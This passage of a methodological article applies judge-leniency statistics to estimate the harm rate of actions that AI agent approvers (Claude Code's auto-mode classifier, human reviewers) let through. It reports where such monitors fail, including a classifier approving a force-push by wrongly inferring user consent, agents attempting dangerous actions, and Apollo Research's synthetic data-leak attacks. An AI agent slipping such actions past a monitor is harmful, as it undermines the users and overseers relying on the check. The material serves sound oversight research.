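Negative weights don't always ruin an estimate. De Chaisemartin showed in 2017 that if some positively weighted cases have effects that match those of the negatively weighted ones, the two groups cancel and the estimate is a valid average for the rest. In the second reviewer example, 100 of the 800 deletions could include 15 harmful ones, the same number as in the 100 uploads. After these cancel, 700 deletions remain, 35 of them harmful, so the estimate of 5% is correct for that group. This doesn't work in the first example, because only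 eight deletions are harmful.

Approvers may also be inconsistent with themselves. A language model can give different answers about the same action on different runs, and a parole judge's decision can depend on the time of day. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) deals with this by requiring only *stochastic monotonicity*, which compares the probabilities of a decision rather than individual decisions.

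Suppose a strict classifier approves a certain command on 40% of runs and a lenient one approves it on 70%. If the runs are independent, there is a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.3) that the strict classifier approves the command and the lenient one blocks it. This violates ordinary monotonicity, but the lenient classifier is still more likely to approve the command. If it is more likely to approve every action, the formula gives an average harm rate, weighting each action in proportion to the difference between the two classifiers' chances of approving it.

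### Judges who hear the same case

Most studies can't check monotonicity directly, because only one judge decides each case. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) uses courts where several judges vote on the same case. The results for three of these courts are below. The percentages refer to cases in which the judges disagreed.

| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
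|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on the panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Monotonicity violated | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Pairs of judges in the wrong order, in those cases | 2.0 of 10 | 2.1 of 10 | 3.3 of 36 |
| Average monotonicity violated | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Total negative weight | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Violations are common, but usually only a few pairs of judges are in the wrong order, so most cases still have a positive weight. *Are strict judges always strict?* (Sigstad, BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) concludes that the resulting bias is remarkably small and that researchers can keep using randomly assigned judges.

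This conclusion depends on how much effects differ between cases. All the weights add up to 1, so a negative weight of 0.09 goes with a positive weight of 1.09. Suppose the positively weighted actions have a harm rate of 5% and the negatively weighted ones are twice as dangerous. The pooled estimate is then

1.09 × 5% − 0.09 × 10% = 4.55%

which is close to 5%. But if the negatively weighted actions had a harm rate of 50%, the estimate would be just 0.95%. Such large differences are possible for agents, since most commands are almost harmless and a few are very dangerous.

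Monotonicity fails less often when only the strictest and most lenient judges are compared, in 4.3% of cases in São Paulo, 2.6% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 1.1% in the US Supreme Court. This makes sense, because when two judges have very different standards, the more lenient one is less likely to be the stricter one on a particular case. However, the negative weight in São Paulo falls only from 0.09 to 0.065, and the comparison leaves out the judges in between.

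### Tests for monotonicity

Analysts who see only one decision per action can still look for signs of trouble. *Leniency Designs* recommends checking that estimated shares lie between 0 and 1, for types of action as well as for harm. Suppose the strict approver let 700 uploads run and the lenient one only 630. The formula would then estimate that uploads make up

(630 − 700) / 700 = −10%

of the marginal actions, which is impossible. The likely explanation is that the usually lenient approver is stricter about uploads.

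Frandsen and colleagues' test uses how average outcomes vary with leniency. Under monotonicity, two approvers with the same leniency must approve the same actions, so their harm totals should match apart from chance. If one approves 9,700 of 10,000 actions and another approves 9,720, the second's approvals can cause at most 20 more harms, so a difference of 40 would mean that at least one assumption is wrong.

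*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) develops a test that uses all the information in the data that could reveal a violation. For agents, the test requires that neither the number of harmful actions that run nor the number of harmless ones falls as leniency increases. The running example passes because harmful runs rise from 18 to 26 to 53 and harmless runs rise from 8,982 to 9,374 to 9,647.

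If the log records costs, the same must be true within every cost range. Suppose six of the strict approver's 18 harms cost between $100 and $500, but only two of the lenient approver's 53 did. Under monotonicity, the lenient approver would have allowed the same kinds of accidents, so it should have at least about six harms in that range. Chance could explain a difference this small, but a similar pattern in a larger dataset would be evidence against the assumptions, even though the total number of harms is consistent with them.

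When Coulibaly and colleagues applied their test to bail data, it rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. They assumed random assignment, so the problem in those cases would be either monotonicity or the exclusion restriction. A design can fail any of these tests because of uneven assignment or other influences on the outcome, so a failure doesn't prove that approvers rank actions differently.

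Passing the usual tests for violations proves even less. Sigstad removed the case identifiers from the panel data, so that each vote looked like a separate decision, and ran those tests to see whether they would find the violations. One common test checks whether judges who are strict in most types of case are also strict in the remaining type. They were, for every type of crime in São Paulo and every constitutional amendment examined in the US data, so this test missed the violations.

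A more detailed version compares neighbouring judges in the strictness ranking. For the nine US justices who decided the most cases together, 13 of the 40 comparisons had the wrong sign, but only one of those was statistically significant. It came from Fourth Amendment cases, where Justice Stevens was more lenient than Justice Ginsburg, although he was stricter overall. It was no longer significant after Sigstad corrected for the number of comparisons.

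The test from Frandsen and colleagues didn't reject monotonicity for any single panel either, even when Sigstad simulated opposite effects for the cases that violated it. It did reject monotonicity when he pooled the panels, but the pooled version needs an additional assumption that fails in these courts. A company's approvers could therefore pass such tests even if the strict ones would allow many actions that the lenient ones would block.

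### People and a classifier on the same dangerous commands

For agents, the closest thing to a judicial panel is Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, because a person and auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports how many commands each side blocked and how often only one of them did, which gives the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
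|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier, the stricter approver, blocked almost everything that the testers blocked. The testers blocked an action that the classifier allowed in only six of the 806 disagreements (0.7%), far fewer than in the courts that Sigstad studied.

Much of this agreement follows from the classifier's high blocking rate. A classifier that blocked 89% of the commands at random would have allowed only about 16 of the 143 that testers blocked. The real classifier allowed six, so it and the testers seem to rank the danger of commands somewhat similarly, but 143 human blocks are too few to show how closely their rankings match.

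An earlier test suggests that reversed actions may be more common in real work. Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' own sessions, chosen because an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine. If employees had denied most of those nine, the share of human blocks that the classifier would have allowed would be well above the 4% (6 of 143) in the tester study.

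In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Users know what they meant, but a classifier has to infer it from their messages, so people and classifiers may rank the same actions differently even if they agree about what each action does.

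### The ranking may reverse on harmless actions

On ordinary work, people may be stricter than the classifier. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Suppose these rates applied to the same 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous and would do harm if they ran. Suppose also that people reject 3% of the harmless actions, and that both sides block dangerous actions as often as they did in the tester study.

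| | People | Classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 297 | 40 | −257 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 14 | 89 | 75 |
| Actions approved | 9,689 | 9,871 | 182 |
| Harms | 86 | 11 | −75 |

The classifier would be more lenient overall but would prevent 75 more harms, so the leniency formula would give −75 / 182 = −41%. At these rates, the classifier is the more lenient approver whenever fewer than about 3.3% of actions are dangerous, which is probably true of everyday coding.

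A company could still conclude from this comparison that the classifier is better, since it blocks less and prevents more harm. But the comparison wouldn't give a harm rate for marginal actions, because when the two approvers disagree, the classifier usually blocks the dangerous actions and allows the harmless ones.

However, the two rejection rates come from different populations. The 3% covers prompts shown to Claude Code users in general, while the 0.4% comes from Anthropic's employees and the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March. The actions may differ too, since Manual mode asks about file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Users may also reject a harmless command because they want the job done another way, so the 3% isn't a pure error rate.

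These differences could change which side is stricter overall. In the table, the classifier would become the stricter approver if people blocked fewer than about 1.2% of the harmless actions. The estimated harm rate would then have the right sign but could still be far too high, because harmless actions that only people block would shrink the difference in leniency.

### Approval fatigue

The same person can also be strict at the start of a session and lenient later. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. We would expect this drop if people stop reading after the first few dozen prompts, but some of it could be because the testers who answered many prompts differed from those who answered few.

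A reviewer who tires like this can't have a fixed place in a ranking of approvers. Suppose a classifier always blocks 10% of dangerous commands. She is stricter than the classifier early on, by seven percentage points, and more lenient later, by five. If half of the commands come early and half late, she blocks 11% on average, only one point more than the classifier. But she blocks at least 3.5% of the commands when the classifier would allow them, and allows at least 2.5% when the classifier would block them.

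The error formula then multiplies any difference in harm between the two groups by 2.5 / 1 = 2.5. If early commands tend to be less harmful than late ones, the estimate could be badly wrong even though the reviewer and the classifier seem to have almost the same standard.

An analyst can avoid this by comparing approvers only at similar points in a session or shift. A company with hired reviewers could also limit the length of their shifts, which would both prevent some harm and make the comparison cleaner.

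### Which pairs of approvers are nested

Two approvers are *nested* if one blocks everything that the other blocks. Some pairs are nested because of how engineers built them, so a company doesn't need to assume or test monotonicity for those pairs.

| Pair of approvers | Nested? |
|---|---|
| One classifier score with two thresholds | Yes, if the score doesn't vary between runs |
| Auto mode's first stage alone and both stages together | Yes, for the same first-stage result |
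| A classifier with and without an additional fixed rule that only blocks | Yes |
| Two versions of one classifier | Mostly |
| One model with different instructions or inputs | Not necessarily |
| Two different models | Unlikely |
| Two people, or a person and a classifier | Unlikely |

If two approvers apply different thresholds to the same score, the stricter one blocks everything the lenient one blocks. Auto mode's two stages are also nested because the second can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so the first stage alone is always a stricter approver than the two stages together.

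Anthropic measured the errors of both configurations:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The marginal actions are the ones that the second stage clears. If ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage would clear about 809 harmless actions and one dangerous one, a marginal harm rate of about 0.1%. A company could estimate the actual rate, without relying on a sample of only 52 dangerous actions, by randomly assigning sessions to the first stage alone or to both stages. But the first stage alone would interrupt a lot of work, so few companies would want to run it for long.

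Adding rules also produces nested approvers, but only if ordinary code enforces the rules, as with Claude Code's deny rules. Claude Code instead inserts custom block rules into the classifier's prompt, which might change the classifier's decision about an unrelated action.

Updates to a classifier can break nesting even when they make it stricter overall. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of these and miss about 18 others. The old, more lenient version would then be the one that caught the attack in about 23% of their disagreements, a much higher share than in the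 disagreements between the testers and the classifier.

Changing the classifier's inputs can have a similar effect. Anthropic tried a version that saw the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. It might also allow some actions that the normal version blocks, such as a routine command the user has just told the agent not to run.

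Different models are even less likely to rank requests in the same order. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models judge the same requests, and the models that were strictest about harmless requests were not always the strictest about harmful ones. Placeholder text in the test requests caused most of the refusals of harmless requests, so the models may agree more closely on real requests.

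### Letting two approvers judge the same action

A company can easily have a second approver record a shadow decision on the same action, whereas courts rarely have several judges decide the same case independently. The company can then count the actions that the stricter approver allows and the more lenient one blocks, instead of assuming that there are none.

This is especially useful when the strict approver is a person and the lenient one is a classifier. The company can run the classifier on every action the person approved. The actions that the classifier would have blocked are the reversed ones, and their outcomes are in the log because they ran. The analyst can then correct the formula:

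h(M) = (difference in harms + harms from reversed actions) / (difference in approvals + number of reversed actions)

In the second reviewer example, the lenient approver would have blocked 100 uploads that the strict one allowed, and 15 of them did harm. If that lenient approver is a classifier, its shadow decisions identify the uploads, and the corrected harm rate is

(35 + 15) / (700 + 100) = 6.25%

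which is the true rate for the deletions. This correction still requires random assignment and the exclusion restriction, but not monotonicity. It also doesn't require the person to make any shadow decisions.

If both approvers are people, the company can ask each to judge a sample of the actions the other reviewed, without seeing the other's decisions. In the São Paulo Appeal Court, the differences between judges' voting rates when they vote first imply that two judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases, but judges on the same panel disagree in only 0.6%. Reviewers who know a colleague's decision might also go along with it, and the sample would then contain too few reversed actions.

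## How much data does a usable estimate need?

The 5% estimate in the running example comes from 35 additional harms, and that number could easily have been 25 or 45 by chance. When harm is rare and approvers approve nearly everything, even tens of thousands of actions may be too few to show whether the marginal ones are dangerous.

### The standard error

A *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically lands from the value that unlimited data would give. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

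Suppose a share h of each approver's proposed actions leads to recorded harm. Each action either does harm or doesn't, so the variance of a single outcome is h(1 − h), and the variance of an average over n actions is h(1 − h)/n. Subtracting one approver's average from another's adds the two variances. The leniency formula then divides by the gap in approval rates, g, which divides the standard error by g as well:

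standard error = √(2h(1 − h) / n) / g

With 10,000 actions per approver and observed harm near 0.2% in both groups, the difference in harm rates has a standard error of 0.00063. Dividing that by the gap in approval rates gives the standard error of the estimate, which is 0.9 percentage points for a seven-point gap and 6.3 points for a one-point gap. With the one-point gap, an estimate of 5% would be consistent with anything from no harm to about 17%.

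In the running example the lenient approver's harm rate is 0.53%, so the standard error is larger, about 1.2 percentage points. A shortcut gives the same answer. The two logs contain 71 harms, so the standard error of the difference in harms is the square root of 71, or about 8.4. Dividing that by the 700 marginal actions gives 1.2 percentage points. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the marginal harm rate is above 2%, but it can't tell whether the rate is 3% or 7%.

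Comparisons between neighbouring approvers are weaker still. Comparing the middle approver with each of its two neighbours gives marginal harm rates of 2% and 9%, with standard errors of 1.7 and 3.0 points. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Justifying the choice of the middle approver would require more data.

### Why small gaps cost so much

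Solving the formula for n shows how many actions each approver needs for a given precision:

n = 2h(1 − h) / (g × standard error)²

| Gap in leniency | Standard error with 10,000 actions each | Actions each for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.3 points | about 1,000 |
| 7 points | 0.9 points | about 8,100 |
| 3 points | 2.1 points | about 44,000 |
| 1 point | 6.3 points | about 399,000 |

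The number of actions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the approvers' approval rates. If the gap shrinks from seven percentage points to one, the estimate needs 7² = 49 times as many actions, or 490,000 per approver instead of 10,000. Development economists know this rule from trials in which few people take up the programme on offer. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives the example of a 10-point difference in take-up, which requires 100 times the sample needed with full take-up.

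Collecting the additional data also causes more harm. At a marginal harm rate of 5%, the lenient approver causes 35 more harms than the strict one over 10,000 actions with a seven-point gap. With a one-point gap, the same precision takes 490,000 actions, over which the lenient approver causes 245 more harms than the strict one. A company that can choose its thresholds should therefore test two that are far apart, as long as the looser one is safe enough to run.

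Shadow decisions can reduce the amount of data needed. Most of the noise in a small-gap comparison comes from harms among actions that both approvers allow. If the strict approver is a classifier, the company can run it on the lenient approver's log, pick out the marginal actions, which only the lenient approver allows, and count their harms directly. With 700 marginal actions and a 5% harm rate, the standard error is 0.8 points. With 100, it is 2.2 points, compared with 6.3 without shadow decisions. The required sample then grows in proportion to 1/g, so a gap one seventh the size needs seven times the data.

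### Many approvers with few actions each

A pool of hired reviewers may include hundreds of people, which biases the estimate, and adding more reviewers won't fix this. The usual method for combining data from many reviewers is *two-stage least squares*. The first stage uses who reviewed an action to predict whether it was approved. In the simplest case, the prediction is that reviewer's approval rate. The second stage relates harm to these predictions.

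A reviewer's approval rate includes the action under study. If a reviewer handles ten actions, approving one of them raises her measured leniency by ten percentage points. Part of the variation in measured leniency therefore reflects which actions she happened to get, so the second stage partly repeats the naive comparison of approved actions with blocked ones. In the running example, that comparison gives 71 harms in 18,700 approved actions, or 0.4%, and zero for blocked actions.

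The size of the bias depends on the *first-stage F statistic*, which compares the spread in reviewers' approval rates with the spread that chance alone would produce. It is close to 1 when reviewers don't really differ. *Leniency Designs* gives the approximation

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ bias of the naive comparison / F

Suppose the same 20,000 actions, with the same 71 harms, go to a larger pool of reviewers, where half apply the strict approver's standard and half apply the lenient approver's.

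| Reviewers | Actions each | Expected F | Two-stage least squares estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | about 410 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 23 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 100 | 3.1 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.1% |

The true marginal harm rate is 5% in every row. The bias makes marginal actions look safer than they are, so it would push a company towards loosening its approvals.

Real studies often have caseloads small enough to cause problems. In *Many (Weak) Judges in Judge-Leniency Designs*, Jochmans (2023) notes that Kling's sentencing data had about 88 cases for each of 52 judges, and that a study of grant applications had 50 judges for just 135 applications. He shows that two-stage least squares gives valid tests only if the cases per judge far outnumber the judges, and concludes that researchers should never use the method for these designs. Two classifiers with 10,000 actions each easily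 meet this condition, but a large review team probably doesn't.

### Leaving out the action itself

The remedy is to measure a reviewer's leniency for each action using only the other actions that reviewer judged, as Maestas and colleagues did for disability examiners. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) reports that over 90% of the studies it surveyed use some version of this.

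Controls complicate it. If reviewers get comparable actions only within the same type and month, the analyst has to measure leniency relative to that group, and the group's average also includes the action under study. An older leave-one-out method overlooks this and can be as biased as two-stage least squares, usually in the opposite direction. The *unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator*, or UJIVE, which Kolesár proposed in 2013, removes the action from both parts. With groups as the only controls, it works as follows:

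1. For each action, calculate the reviewer's approval rate on her other actions in the group.
2. Calculate the group's approval rate, replacing the decision on this action with the rate from step 1.
3. Subtract the second rate from the first. This is the reviewer's relative leniency for this action.
4. Multiply each action's relative leniency by its recorded harm and add up the results over all actions.
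5. Do the same with approval (1 or 0) in place of harm.
6. Divide the total from step 4 by the total from step 5.

Suppose reviewers approve 92 of a group of 100 network requests, and one of them approves nine of her ten. The simple measure puts her two points below the group for every request. UJIVE instead leaves the current request out of both her approval rate and the group's. For a request she approved, her rate is 88.9% (eight of the other nine) and the group's is 91.9%, so her relative leniency is −3 points. For the request she blocked, her rate is 100% and the group's is 93%, so her relative leniency is +7 points. Her average is still about −2, but approving a request no longer raises the leniency measure used for that request.

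Software does all this in one step. *Leniency Designs* advises against building a leniency measure by hand and using it in an ordinary regression, because small differences in how the analyst handles controls can bring the bias back.

Spreading the same actions over more reviewers makes the estimate less precise, even with a method that removes the bias. In a simplified model, Jochmans finds that the usual standard error must be multiplied by about √(F / (F − 1)), where F is the expected F. This raises the standard error from 1.2 to 1.5 points for the 200 reviewers above, and from 1.2 to 3.0 points for the 2,000 reviewers.

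Researchers used to discard a design if F was below 10. Chyn and colleagues recommend against this, because selecting studies that way can worsen the distortion. They would instead go ahead only if approval and leave-one-out leniency are positively correlated. In their simulations with 100 judges and 100 defendants each, the leave-one-out method never rejected the true effect too often, however little the judges differed. Jochmans, however, finds that conventional standard errors can be far too small when caseloads are small. In their own example, Chyn and colleagues keep only bail judges with at least 200 cases, and they suggest checking whether other cutoffs change the result.

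### What the correction changed for patents

*Leniency Designs* uses patent data to test whether winning a first patent makes a startup more inventive later, and the results show how much the choice of method can matter. Examiners approved 65% of the 32,514 first applications. The table gives the estimated effect of approval in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Later outcome | UJIVE | Two-stage least squares | Naive comparison |
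|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for another patent | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Wins another patent | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| Later patents get cited | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 16.4 (0.5) |

For later applications, two-stage least squares gives almost the same estimate as the naive comparison. In all three rows, its estimate lies between the naive and UJIVE estimates, as the theory predicts, but the UJIVE estimates are so noisy that chance could explain some of this pattern.

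The standard errors differ more clearly. Those from two-stage least squares, the older method, are a quarter to a third the size of UJIVE's, and *Leniency Designs* attributes this to the same overfitting that causes the bias. Two-stage least squares puts the effect on later applications between about 20 and 26 points, while UJIVE gives a range of about 6 to 28.

These outcomes are also common. About 40% of the startups applied for another patent, while fewer than 1% of the actions in the running example cause harm. A company with 32,514 reviewed actions could have fewer than a hundred harmful ones in its data.

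### Clustering by the unit of assignment

The formulas so far assume that the company assigns each action to an approver separately. If it assigns whole sessions instead, one careless session can produce several harms under the same approver, so the log contains less independent information than it would if the same number of actions had been assigned separately.

If harms came in groups of five, each group from one session, the 71 harms in the example would amount to about 14 independent incidents. The standard error of the difference in harms would rise from 8.4 to √(5 × 71) = 18.8. The standard error of the marginal harm rate would rise from 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would no longer rule out zero.

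*Clustered* standard errors allow for this by treating all the actions in a group as one unit. *Leniency Designs* and Chyn and colleagues both recommend choosing groups that match how the actions were assigned to approvers.

| What the company assigns at random | Cluster by | When measuring leniency, leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | No clustering | The action |
| Each session | Session | The whole session |
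| Each user | User | All of the user's actions |
| Each shift's queue | Shift | The whole shift |

The last column matters because actions in the same session share causes that the log may not record, such as a user's vague instructions. If only the action under study were left out when measuring an approver's leniency, those causes would still affect the estimate through the session's other actions. Each approver also needs several sessions, users or shifts, or no data will be left to measure their leniency.

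Many researchers cluster by judge instead, often to be cautious. *Leniency Designs* argues that the assignment process never justifies this, and that doing so can overstate the uncertainty.

### Measuring harm

Severity grades can replace the yes-or-no label. On the scale Anthropic used for flagged Claude Code sessions, 0 meant a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace and 10 meant irreversible, company-wide harm. An analyst can use such a scale to apply the leniency formula separately to harm above each grade.

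Serious harm is rarer, so estimates of its rate are noisier relative to their size. If two of the strict approver's harms and eight of the lenient one's are graded 7 or higher, the marginal rate of serious harm is 6 / 700 = 0.9%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. Averaging the grades would use more of the data, but it assumes that going from 1 to 2 is as bad as going from 9 to 10. Measuring harm in dollars avoids that assumption, but a single incident can make up most of the total. If one incident accounted for $20,000 of the lenient approver's $37,000 in damage, removing it would cut the estimated cost per marginal action from $50 to $21.

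Some harms also take time to discover. If the company switches from the strict approver to the lenient one and analyses the logs too soon, it will have found a smaller share of the harms under the lenient approver than under the strict one, and the estimate will be too low. Running both approvers over the same dates and following every action for the same number of days prevents this.

Thousands of sessions are too many to inspect by hand, so companies will probably have a model grade them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why the raw grades are misleading when the events being counted are rare. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases it correctly clears. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, a grader would flag about 106 harms under the strict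 approver instead of 18, because it would wrongly flag about 90 of the 8,982 harmless actions that ran. Under the lenient approver it would flag about 144.

Most of these false alarms cancel in the subtraction. The graded marginal rate is 38 / 700, or about 5.45%, and the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend restores the true value:

(graded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.0545 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 5%

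The noise doesn't cancel, though. Even if the company knew the grader's error rates exactly, the standard error would double to about 2.5 points, and the company would need more than four times as many actions to make up for that.

The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates under both approvers. Its specificity might be 99% on the strict approver's sessions but 99.5% on the lenient approver's if sessions with many refusals look more suspicious to it. The graded difference would then be −10 harms, and the corrected marginal rate would be −2.7%.

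Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He used models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and a correction that assumed equal error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group, and the difference between groups. Reporting these isn't enough when harm is this rare, because half a point of specificity reversed the sign above.

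People can remove most of the problem by checking every action the grader flags, which in the example means about 250 actions instead of 18,700. This removes the false alarms but not the 10% of harms the grader missed. If the grader misses the same share under both approvers, the estimate falls only to 4.5%. Measuring that share requires known harms, which are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test its classifier on, because Claude first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then someone has to notice and label it.

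### A procedure for a team with approval logs

Some of the necessary records may already exist. Claude Code can export an event for each permission decision. Anthropic says the event includes the tool, the time, the order within the session, whether the action was accepted or rejected, and whether the decision came from a setting, a script or the user. For a leniency design, a team would also need the approver originally assigned, its version and threshold, the exact action proposed, any later attempt at it, and any harm, including its severity and the date someone found it.

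The steps below follow the order of the checklist in *Leniency Designs*, with a precision check added early because it can make the remaining steps unnecessary.

1. **Write down how actions reach approvers.** Note the unit of assignment and anything that has to be held fixed, such as the type of action. If users chose their own approvers, stop and arrange a randomised comparison.
2. **Calculate the expected standard error.** This needs only the leniency gap, the number of actions and a rough harm rate. If the company would loosen its approvals at a marginal harm rate of 2% but not at 5%, it needs a standard error of about one point, or roughly 14,000 actions per approver at the rates in the running example. If the logs fall far short, widen the gap or collect more data before grading any outcomes.
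3. **Test for balance** on characteristics fixed before assignment. If a large imbalance remains within comparable groups, stop.
4. **Check that leniency predicts approval.** With many reviewers, use the leave-one-out measure, and stop if the correlation isn't positive.
5. **Look for other differences between approvers**, such as review time and the wording of refusals. If they differ, report the effect of switching approvers and not a marginal harm rate.
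6. **Grade the outcomes** without showing the graders which approver handled the session, after the same follow-up period for every action.
7. **Estimate the marginal harm rate.** Use the simple ratio for two or three approvers with large caseloads and UJIVE for a large pool, and cluster by the unit of assignment. Report the naive comparison next to it.
8. **Test monotonicity**, with shadow decisions if possible. If the approvers often disagree in the wrong direction, correct for the reversed actions or report only the total difference in harm.
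9. **Describe the marginal actions** by tool, task and severity, so that readers can judge which other actions the estimate might apply to.

A team that is still collecting data should decide in advance how many actions to include. If it checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look significant, it will find differences that aren't there far more often than its nominal error rate. It should also set a limit on serious harm and switch off the lenient approver if that limit is reached, whatever the sample size. A trial that ends this way will tend to overstate the lenient approver's danger, because it stops just after a chance cluster of harmful actions.
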